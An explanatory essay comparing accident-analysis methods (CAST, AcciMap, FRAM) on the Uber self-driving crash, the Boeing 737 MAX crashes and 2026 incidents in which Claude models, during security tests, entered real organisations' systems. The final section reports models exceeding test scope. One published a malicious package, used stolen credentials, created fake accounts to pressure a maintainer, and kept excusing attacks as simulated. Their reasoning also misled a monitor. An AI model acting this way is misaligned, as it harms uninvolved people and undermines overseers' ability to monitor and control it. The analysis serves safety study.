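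The final investigation named the operator's failure to monitor the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. This is close to the kind of explanation that systemic methods are meant to avoid. However, 14 of the report's 19 findings concern Uber or governments, and they make her behaviour much easier to understand. People are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and they get worse as the system improves, which researchers call automation complacency. The operator had driven this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

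Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded the software's performance on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person would also have made it harder for the operator to watch television during the drive.

Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken the rule on phones, and dismissed nine of them. It could not say how many recordings it had checked, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of the operator in the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017 for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required anyone to check where she was looking while driving.

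Nobody at the top of Uber's self-driving division had safety as their main job. The head of operations acted as safety manager without experience in safety management, and there was no formal safety plan. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* also describes a technical team for system safety but no separate division for operational safety. Instead, the company's general "norms", such as "We make bold bets", guided safety.

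The final report is a good check on the earlier analyses, but most of its data came from Uber. The group that documented the software consisted of an NTSB investigator and one person each from Uber and Volvo. Investigators could compare Uber's data on the car's speed and movements with Volvo's recorders, but those recorders held no data on how Uber's software had classified Herzberg.

### Finding by finding

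In this table, "yes" means the analysis included the finding in 2018. "Could have" means an analyst with the NTSB's facts could have added the finding without going beyond the method's normal use.

| Finding | AcciMap | CAST | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification kept changing and was never right | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Software discarded tracking history at each change | Could have, as a box | Could have, as a flaw in the software's process model | Could have, as a coupling between classifying and predicting |
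| No crossing goal away from crosswalks | Could have | Could have, as a flawed requirement | Could have |
| One-second suppression of braking | Could have, but no natural place for the timing | Could have, as a late control action | Could have, as a delay |
| Alert came too late | Partly, as no alert | Partly, as no alert | Partly, as no alert |
| City Safety was off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator was watching her phone | Yes, though disputed | Partly, as a gap in training | Partly, as poor monitoring |
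| Automation complacency | Could have | Could have, in the operator's process model | Could have, as ordinary variation |
| Change from two operators to one | Partly, but no natural place for the change | Could have | Could have |
| Uber rarely reviewed its recordings | Could have | Could have, as missing feedback | Could have, as a function |
| Weak safety culture, no safety plan | Could have | Could have | No natural place |
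| No government review of test plans | Yes | Yes | Could have, as a function |
| Pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, possibly impaired | Yes | Partly | Partly |

None of the three analyses included the discarded history, the missing goal, the delay in braking or the unwatched recordings. The NTSB had to get these facts from Uber, so their absence is not a fault in the methods. A better test of each method is whether it would have led someone to ask for them.

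CAST is most useful for analyzing the software. It requires the analyst to reconstruct each controller's process model, and the software's model can be stated exactly. That model was a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a predicted path, and each change of class erased part of the list. An analyst who examined the list at half-second intervals would have seen the problem quickly.

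FRAM also suits this failure, perhaps better than it suits any other part of the crash. A program that identifies objects from noisy sensor data will ordinarily change some classifications, and one change would have done very little harm. The danger came from the combination of frequent changes, a rule that restarted the path prediction after each one, and an operator who was often looking down. Hollnagel's concept of functional resonance describes that combination well. But the analyst has to draw "classify the object" and "predict its path" as separate functions to see it, and the description by Stanton and colleagues mentions only classification.

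An AcciMap can also show the discarded history and, usefully, who approved the rule, but nothing in the method leads the analyst to look for that history.

AcciMap's strength at the upper levels also looks less secure after the final report. An SAE committee had issued guidelines for on-road testing in March 2015, three years before the crash, yet the AcciMap and CAST analyses both start from an absence of standards, including SAE standards for such tests. The guidelines set no performance criteria, but according to the NTSB they gave some guidance on training and overseeing operators. So the claim that Uber had no technical guidance on testing was wrong, and the chain of influence that Stanton and colleagues drew from missing standards down to the late intervention loses much of its support. Their findings about state and federal governments held up better. Arizona required no application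 or safety plan before tests with an operator on board, and federal safety assessments were voluntary. Appicharla observes that the NTSB's recommendations implicitly use Rasmussen's framework, so some of this agreement may arise because the NTSB and AcciMap look for causes in the same places.

The final investigation also weakened the support for two smaller items on the AcciMap, the choice of eight-hour shifts and the unlit road. The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. When they visited the site at night, they found that the street lights lit the pedestrian's path well enough for an attentive operator to see her.

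The fault tree, an older method, did better than all three on complacency. Of the eight written accounts by Stanton and colleagues, only the fault tree account mentions the operator's "sense of complacency about the reliability of the automation". This is probably because a fault tree makes the analyst keep asking what led to each event, and complacency is an obvious answer to why she was watching television.

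The tenet that AcciMap could not represent was important in this crash. Over the preceding months, Uber removed the second operator, seldom checked on the remaining one and let its drug testing lapse, all while City Safety was off during tests. This gradual loss of safeguards fits Rasmussen's account of drift, but an AcciMap would show the losses side by side without showing their order. The fleet's record gave little warning, since another vehicle hit Uber's in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode.

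### Control or feedback?

Stanton and colleagues conclude from their CAST analysis that the failures had to do "mainly with control rather than feedback". This was doubtful even on the facts known in 2018. Their own list of feedback flaws includes feedback that the design does not provide, which fits the missing warning to the operator, and sensors that give incorrect information, which arguably fits the misclassified pedestrian. The distinction is difficult partly because an alert is both an output of the software and feedback to the operator, so an analyst can classify a missing alert as a failure of either control or feedback.

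The final report shows that the conclusion does not hold for Uber itself. Uber had a rule against phone use, covered it in training, put up posters near the drivers' lounge and dismissed people who broke it. The CAST analysis, which found that Uber's training did not guard against phone use, gives the impression that this control was missing. The NTSB criticised Uber for not having operators sign the rule separately, but the operators almost certainly knew about it. Uber lacked regular information about whether they obeyed it, though it already had the cameras to get that information.

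Information about the road may also have been lost. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies. They could report software errors on the tablet, and they had a 10- to 15-minute debriefing after each shift. Yet the software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block. The reports may never have reached the engineers who wrote the prediction rules, or they may have arrived without anyone acting on them. Only the first would be a failure of feedback, and the published findings do not settle which happened. According to the NTSB, the consultants whom Uber hired after the crash recommended additional "communications and feedback mechanisms".

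The limits on braking, the disabled City Safety and the empty passenger seat were all failures of control, and better information alone would not have stopped the car, so it would be equally wrong to say "feedback rather than control". The original conclusion still holds fairly well for government, because Arizona had hardly any controls for feedback to inform. The 2018 analysis was probably unbalanced because outsiders could look up Arizona's rules but could not have known how seldom Uber's supervisors watched the recordings.

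## The Boeing 737 MAX, where the automation did what its designers wrote

The Tempe investigators could explain Uber's written rules much better than its classifier. Two airliner crashes show how far an investigation can get when engineers wrote all of the automation. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed southeast of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both, a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

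### Four steps and a false reading

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. This is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing wrote MCAS to counter the tendency by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original logic, which comes down to four steps:

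1. Start if the autopilot is off, the flaps are fully retracted and one angle-of-attack sensor reads above a threshold that depends on speed.
2. Tilt the stabilizer to bring the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
3. When the reading falls below the threshold, tilt the stabilizer back.
4. If the pilots use the trim switches on their control wheels, stop. If the reading is still high five seconds later, go back to step 2.

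The figures in step 2 come from *Integrating Swiss Cheese and STAMP Model* (David, Momoh and colleagues, 2026). If the sensor is working, its reading falls as the nose drops, and the program finishes at step 3. If the sensor is stuck on a high reading, the program never reaches step 3, and each correction by the pilots only starts another five-second wait.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS brought the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots fully countered it every time except the last few. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault. They moved two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

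*Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023) reports that Boeing first responded to the crash by pointing to the airline's maintenance and suggesting that the pilots were at fault. About a week later, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the danger. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, then ordered a change to the flight manual, instructing crews to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position.

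The Ethiopian crew did use the switches. But the captain's earlier trim corrections had not fully reversed the nose-down movement, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, they apparently reconnected the electric trim and made two brief corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This crash makes it hard to blame the first one only on the pilots not knowing the remedy.

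### The pilots Boeing assumed

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating set the safety requirements for the design, and David and colleagues point out that a "major" hazard did not require a second sensor.

Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning or the column getting heavier, and would hold the nose up with the column or the trim switches. It also assumed that if the stabilizer kept moving, they would follow the runaway stabilizer procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

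Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the failed sensor that might cause the movement. On the accident flights, the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those pilots therefore had several problems to diagnose rather than the single one tested in the simulator, and the stall warning suggested that the nose was too high while MCAS was pushing it too low.

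Boeing's expectations of pilots had been safer on its earlier aircraft. *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an engineer's post on the blog Satcom Guru, quotes a review by several aviation authorities on how the MAX differed. On every earlier Boeing, a pilot could stop a runaway stabilizer just by moving the column, but MCAS overrode that protection. Pilots' habits and Boeing's assumptions about them both came from aircraft on which pulling back on the column had worked for about 60 years.

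### What CAST found in the assessment process

*Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Lopes Rose, supervised by Leveson, applies CAST to both crashes. It examines why the industry's standard process, described in the guidelines ARP4754 and ARP4761, had not found the dangerous interaction between the sensor, the software and the pilots. Lopes Rose identifies four weaknesses in the guidelines. Workshop slides of the same title, signed Rose (2024), illustrate these weaknesses with examples from the MAX.

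The first weakness is that an analyst using ARP4761 assumes crews will follow documented procedures in foreseeable conditions. This assumption affects a hazard's severity rating, which in turn affects the design. The reasoning for MCAS was circular because Boeing justified relying on one sensor by assuming that pilots would cope with a false activation, but when that sensor failed, it also set off alerts that made coping harder.

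The guidelines also give engineers little help in finding assumptions they do not know they are making. Boeing had written down its assumption that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. Rose found that Boeing had also assumed, without writing it down, that a false MCAS activation would look continuous. But MCAS stopped at its limit, stopped when the pilots used their trim switches, and waited five seconds before starting again. The runaway stabilizer checklist was for movement that "occurs continuously", so a pilot could reasonably have thought the checklist did not apply.

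A third weakness concerns accidents in which equipment works as intended. Analysts using fault trees combine the probabilities of individual failures, but they cannot easily assign a meaningful probability to a mistake in the requirements or an unsafe combination of normal functions. One of Boeing's fault trees in Rose's slides gives a probability below one in a billion for a branch that includes false MCAS activation caused by faulty inputs. That figure is little help in judging the risk that MCAS would respond to a bad reading as its designers intended.

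Finally, the guidelines handle circular causes poorly. They tell analysts to combine a failure with an operational event, such as flying outside the normal range of speeds and angles, and to make sure the two are independent. Rose questions whether a false MCAS activation and leaving the normal range were independent. They could not have been, because nose-down trim that the pilots do not fully correct makes an aircraft dive and gain speed.

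Rose claims that most other analyses identified the flawed assumptions without systematically questioning the methods that had failed to catch them. This is a little unfair to the NTSB, which in 2019 recommended that the FAA develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots and then revise its guidance. The NTSB also cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". The thesis contributes most through its specific findings, especially the hidden assumption about continuous movement, which is the kind of process model flaw that CAST analysts look for.

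Lopes Rose proposes STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance, as the remedy. In the thesis, Lopes Rose applied STPA to the systems involved in the crashes and found that it helped to check assumptions about pilots, reveal new ones, assess intended behaviour and understand circular causes. But Lopes Rose already knew how the aircraft had crashed, so the analysis does not show that Boeing's engineers would have found the problem in time by using STPA.

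An FAA-sponsored project offers some further evidence. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that most participating experts from regulators, NASA and the UN's aviation agency thought STPA would catch the MAX's problems more reliably than current methods. But these experts also knew the outcome, some had missed part of the discussion of the crashes, and John Thomas wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. The project's practical exercises are more convincing, because participants applied STPA to real systems without knowing what had gone wrong with them and found flaws that teams using standard methods had overlooked.

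The participants also said that a company that finds new dangers with STPA has little reason to tell its regulator, because doing so could delay certification and bring questions that its competitors do not face.

### Swiss cheese and a wider view

David and colleagues combined STAMP with James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model, in which each defence is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Their slices are design, certification, maintenance, pilot training and the crew's response. Their control structure has the FAA at the top, Boeing in the middle and the pilots at the bottom, with poor feedback between them. The FAA delegated certification tasks to Boeing and did not fully understand MCAS, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

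The combination proved useful because the control structure has no box for an airline or its mechanics, but the Swiss Cheese table has a row for maintenance. In that row, David and colleagues record that nobody had properly tested a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and that the crew of the previous flight had not fully reported the fault. A fuller control structure could have shown the same facts.

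Their numerical comparison of the old and new MCAS adds very little. They calculate how far each version would move the stabilizer from zero over ten seconds and treat less movement as better control, so a version that never did anything would get a perfect score. The new version scores better mainly because they assume a limit of 0.9 degrees for it instead of 2.5. The service record is better evidence. The original design had two fatal crashes in about 400,000 flight hours. That rate would produce about 15 in three million hours, but David and colleagues report none in more than three million hours since the redesign. But Boeing and the regulators changed the software and the training together, so the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

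Researchers also disagree about how far to look beyond the software. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, quotes Daniels and Tudor's view that MCAS correctly implemented bad requirements, and that engineers should write better ones in languages that a computer can check. Appicharla objects that this ignores managers, regulators and other organisational causes. The objection seems right, because checking that requirements are consistent doesn't show how a pilot will interpret a shaking control column. NASA's *Analyses of the Boeing 737-MAX Accidents* suggests a partial answer, which is to model the designers' and the pilots' views of the system separately and look for conflicts between them.

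None of these studies is an AcciMap or FRAM analysis, but both methods could add something. A FRAM diagram would show the sensor's reading as one output coupled to the stall warning, the airspeed and altitude displays, and MCAS. An analyst following those couplings would see that one bad reading affects them all at once, which Boeing's simulator test missed. The upper rows of an AcciMap would show competition from Airbus and the weaknesses that, according to Sterman and Quinn, a government inspector found in the FAA's oversight. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, so they had already looked well beyond the pilots and the software.

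The NTSB compared the pilots' difficulties with those on Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the crew could not work out the problem from the series of failure messages, and recommended studying a dedicated warning. Salmon, Walker and Stanton analysed how information was distributed among the crew, cockpit and aircraft, and concluded that the whole system had lost awareness of the situation, not just the pilots. Their analysis traces which information reached whom, though an aircraft is not aware of anything in the ordinary sense. The same approach would suit the MAX, because its pilots had to infer the cause from its effects even though the sensors disagreed by 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other.

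### Asking the same questions of a trained component

An investigator can explain fairly briefly which MCAS requirements were wrong, who approved them and on what assumption. The requirements let the program act on one sensor and act again after each correction by the pilots. Boeing rated the hazard, and the FAA approved the assumptions behind the rating. Both relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond quickly.

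An investigator can also work out from the written logic, without running a simulation, what a different version would have done. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and, according to David and colleagues, uses a disagreement of 5.5 degrees as its limit. The sensors disagreed by far more than that on both accident flights, so the new version should not have activated on either.

Suppose instead that Boeing had trained a model on records of past flights to set the stabilizer from dozens of readings. After a crash, engineers could feed the recorded readings into the saved model and probably reproduce the command, but they would find no line of code that made it act on one sensor. They would have to change the readings one at a time to see which mattered. They would also need to find out whether the training flights included any with a broken sensor, whether training had penalised pushing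 the nose down in level flight, and whether anyone had tested the model with one reading 20 degrees too high.

| Question | MCAS | A trained replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it act? | Read the logic | Experiment on the saved model |
| What was it meant to do? | Read the requirements | Compare the training objective with what the designers wanted |
| What did the designers overlook? | Examine requirements and tests | Examine training data and tests |
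| Who approved it, and on what evidence? | Boeing and the FAA, on a hazard assessment | Still has an answer |
| What did they expect the pilots to do? | Recognise the problem and respond quickly | Still has an answer |
| How far could it move the stabilizer? | 2.5 degrees each time, repeatedly | Still has an answer if engineers set a limit |
| Does the repair work? | Check the new logic, then test it | Test it again, including cases that used to work |

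The new MCAS must not activate while the sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, so a single such activation would show that it had broken its rule. If a model were instead required to be right in 99.9% of cases, one wrong command would not show that it had failed the requirement, even if the command caused a crash. The investigator would have to check whether the tests had measured that rate in conditions like those of the accident.

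The difference between MCAS and a trained model is smaller than it first appears, because most of the causes investigators found in the MAX crashes lay outside MCAS's logic. If MCAS had been a trained model, they could still have criticised the simulator tests, the missing pages in the manual and the FAA's oversight. Engineers could also have put written rules around the model, such as a comparison of the two sensors and a limit on total stabiliser movement, and checked those rules in the ordinary way.

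Readable logic did not prevent the accidents. The five-second wait and the checklist's word "continuously" were both in writing before the first crash, and someone could have compared them. With a trained model, the designers would have had no written five-second rule to compare with the checklist. They could have found such a pattern only by running the model with a faulty sensor long enough to see it repeat.

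## The 2026 incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests

MCAS followed rules that engineers had written. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the component that acted was a trained language model, and Anthropic could rerun copies of it with altered evidence to find out why it acted as it did.

Before releasing a Claude model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The model runs without the safeguards that block such work in released models, so that the test can measure what it is able to do. A contractor, Irregular, built the environments for the exercises involved in the 2026 incidents. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet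 access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, reported the first disclosure on 30 July, days after OpenAI had revealed a similar incident. OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it described three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic published a fuller account in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers all four:

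- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then entered a machine belonging to an outsider and read one person's personal information.
- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target. In one run it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
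- **An internal research model** lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it recognised the company as real.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

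Nobody appears to have published a CAST, AcciMap or FRAM analysis of any of these incidents. The closest work, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses Leveson's theory to look for ways people might lose control of AI systems in general. The three analyses below are therefore original illustrations based on public facts, nearly all of which come from Anthropic. Anthropic has also engaged METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, to investigate.

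All three analyses concern the Mythos 5 run, which has the fullest record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident reports usually leave out sensitive material such as a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes between actions. Anthropic released that material for this run.

### What Mythos 5 did

Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of 1,881. By about action 70, it had committed to publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so that the fictional target would install it. It spent most of the run trying to open an account there, which included looking for a phone number and money to pay for one. It published the package at about action 1,400, and PyPI removed it within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

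At action 81, the model wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's registration page seemed like the real internet. At the next action, it wrote that publishing on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, it concluded this because it did not recognise the certificate authorities for its secure connections and because the systems showed a date in 2026. The authorities were genuine and the date was correct.

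### CAST: a false belief that the testers shared

A CAST analyst would record the loss as malicious code running on outside systems and an intrusion into a real company's database. The hazard was that a model instructed to attack and lacking its usual safeguards could reach systems outside the exercise. This hazard leads to two safety constraints: the test environment must not connect to outside systems, and the model must not act on a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

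Mythos 5's prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope. The model did not need a prohibition while that statement was true, but once the connection was open, nothing in the prompt prohibited the model from using it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

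| Controller | Part in the loss | Process model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Supplied an environment with an open connection | Did not know that the connection was open | No check of every route to the internet |
| Anthropic's testers | Started the run without safeguards or a stated scope | The environment was sealed | Automated review of a sample of transcripts, after the fact |
| Mythos 5 | Published the package and used the credentials | "This is a simulation" | Many signs that the systems were real |
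| Anthropic's model developers | Left out some training tasks that reward a model for stopping | The tasks might make the model lazy, and little evidence showed that they would help | No earlier test had mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no solution in scope |

The testers and the model began with the same false belief because the prompt contained the testers' mistake. By action 81, the model had better evidence than the testers did and had written some of it down. Neither company knew about the open connection until July. Someone reading the transcript during the run could have stopped it more than 1,300 actions before the package went out. This is the most useful finding in the CAST analysis, and it does not depend on the model's internal workings.

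The entry for the model can also be much fuller than the one line that Walsh and Schulker wrote for the hospital algorithm. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly concluded in its reasoning that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the run from many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. When restarted shortly after it committed to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

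A wrong process model does not fully explain the actions, though. Anthropic restarted the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the systems were real. The evidence raised the share of new runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without it. Only a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of the runs.

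In Leveson's theory, a controller has both a process model and a control algorithm, the procedure it uses to choose actions. Here the fault lay partly in the control algorithm, since the Claude model's actions hardly changed when its stated view of the situation did. An analyst who recorded only that it "thought it was in a simulation" would have missed that fault.

### AcciMap: the contractor, the scanner and the empty rows

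On an AcciMap, the same incident spreads over the six usual levels, here from the bottom up:

1. **Equipment and surroundings.** The test machines had an open connection, and a public repository accepted packages from a newly registered account.
2. **Processes and activities.** Mythos 5 published the package. Automatic scanners at outside companies installed it, and one scanner exposed its owner's credentials.
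3. **Technical and operational management.** Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access. Neither had checked every connection, and the prompt set no scope.
4. **Company management.** Anthropic relied largely on the configuration of the environment as its only defence. A company-wide security effort that began in April had overlooked outside evaluations. Anthropic had also chosen a version of Mythos 5 that its employees found more usable, over one with more training in when to stop.
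5. **Regulatory bodies and associations.** Testers had no common practice on internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then allowed it as standard.
6. **Government.** Unknown.

The AcciMap includes the owners of the affected systems, whom the CAST table left out. Anthropic believes that the security company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The company was not at fault for being attacked, and such a scanner is meant to install unknown packages. The exposed credentials still contributed to the incident, and they suggest a fix unrelated to AI: keeping valuable credentials away from any machine that runs untrusted software. A CAST analyst could find this fix by drawing a wider boundary, but the chain of influence on an AcciMap leads directly to it.

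An AcciMap of all four incidents would also show their common factor, with arrows leading to each from the misconfigured environments that one contractor had built. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, lists the July cases as separate incidents.

The upper rows are much harder to fill. Anthropic's accounts do not mention any law or standard that required a check on the environment. Until somebody has searched for one, a question mark is safer than a box saying that none existed. Stanton and colleagues added such a box for the Uber crash, although SAE had published guidelines on road testing three years earlier. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the test environment is part of the threat and not neutral equipment, and standards bodies could start from that conclusion if they take up the subject.

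### FRAM: how a true briefing became a false one

A FRAM analyst would start with the functions that every such test needs and then record how they varied on this run.

| Function | Ordinary output | Output on this run |
|---|---|---|
| Configure the test environment | A sealed network | An open connection |
| Design the exercise | A route to the flag inside the environment | A route that seemed to lead through PyPI |
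| Brief the model | A true statement that it has no internet access | The same statement, now false |
| Judge whether a system is real | "Simulated", correctly | "Simulated", wrongly |
| Search for the flag | Persistent attempts inside the exercise | Persistent attempts outside it |
| Review the transcripts | A check after the run | A check too late to prevent harm |

The important coupling runs from the first function to the third. A sealed network is a precondition for a true briefing, and the briefing controls how the model judges what it finds. The open connection therefore gave the model a way out and also turned the briefing into a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

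Hollnagel's principle that success and failure have the same sources fits the model's persistence. Anthropic notes that security tests favour models that keep trying and find ways around obstacles. That behaviour helps a model find the flag in a sealed environment, but on an open network it led Mythos 5 to take hundreds of actions trying to open an account. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first search led to a break-in, but *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* warns against reading such figures as an incident rate, and some of those runs may never have had a working connection.

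FRAM also highlights timing. Near the points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A briefing at the start of a run of 1,881 actions might therefore lose much of its effect long before it is needed.

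An instruction at the start could work better than these figures suggest, because the model would not yet have a plan to continue. But Anthropic later built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate in ordinary tests is probably lower, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, but stating the scope is clearly not enough by itself.

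### What each analysis would change

All three analyses lead first to sealing the environment and checking it. After that they differ:

- The CAST analysis supports writing the scope as an instruction and having a monitor that can stop a run. It also supports giving the model a way to end the task, since the internal research model always gave up within four turns of losing its target when Anthropic offered it one in a rerun.
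- The AcciMap leads to contract terms for outside testers, common rules for the industry and safer scanners.
- FRAM adds that testers should check the network just before each briefing, repeat the limits during long runs and end any exercise that has become impossible.

Anthropic's August guidance already contains most of this. In it, Anthropic asks partners to isolate their environments, verify them before every evaluation, confirm that each exercise has a solution, state the scope and monitor runs as they happen. The guidance does not include repeated reminders or protection for outside scanners. The overlap is only weak evidence for the three methods, because these illustrations were made with knowledge of the guidance and the later experiments.

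Neither the guidance nor most of these recommendations would change the model. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that outside security experts also saw operational controls as the bigger lesson. Such controls would be enough if the open connection explained everything the model did.

### Operational failure or misalignment

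In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which AISI (2026) describes as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given. In September, Anthropic changed its verdict and found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to a model deciding to break out, which is compatible with the September verdict but covers only half of it.

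A separate incident helps to distinguish the two explanations because a misconfigured connection cannot account for it. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then repeated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Sealing Irregular's network would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it would not have removed the behaviour, which later testers could still have encountered.

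All three methods can record the September finding without saying what the model wanted. A CAST analysis would record that the model's process model hardly changed with feedback and that its actions hardly changed with its process model. An AcciMap box could read "model continues after signs that systems are real". In FRAM, the output of the function "judge whether a system is real" varies with what the model has already done. Anthropic measured each of these as a frequency.

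Words such as "rationalised" imply that the model suspected the environment was real. Anthropic looked for evidence of this with tools that translate a model's internal activity into sentences. They gave signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions in which the written reasoning called the environment simulated. Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence because the tools can invent things. An analyst can leave open what the model believed and still record that its reasoning interfered with monitoring. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the transcript, the system flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat them as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In CAST terms, the model was a controller whose account of events corrupted the feedback about its own behaviour.

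### Why training produced the behaviour

The methods can trace the causes back to training decisions. Leveson's structure has a hierarchy for development, and an AcciMap has a row for management, so either can include the choice to leave out tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. The methods cannot show how much that choice mattered. Anthropic tested this by taking a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continuing to train it with more of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released model, trained without these tasks, scored about 4.1.

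This shows that the omitted tasks would have helped, but not where the tendency came from. Anthropic flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of training episodes early in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it, so that stage of training does not appear to have strengthened the habit. In about 0.025% of episodes, it also found that the model acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused this on the grounds that the situation was simulated. Many training tasks are simulations, so the model may plausibly have learned to assume one whenever it was unsure, but Anthropic did not find a single root cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a later model showed less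 tendency to escape in controlled tests, so developers can evidently reduce the behaviour without knowing what first caused it.

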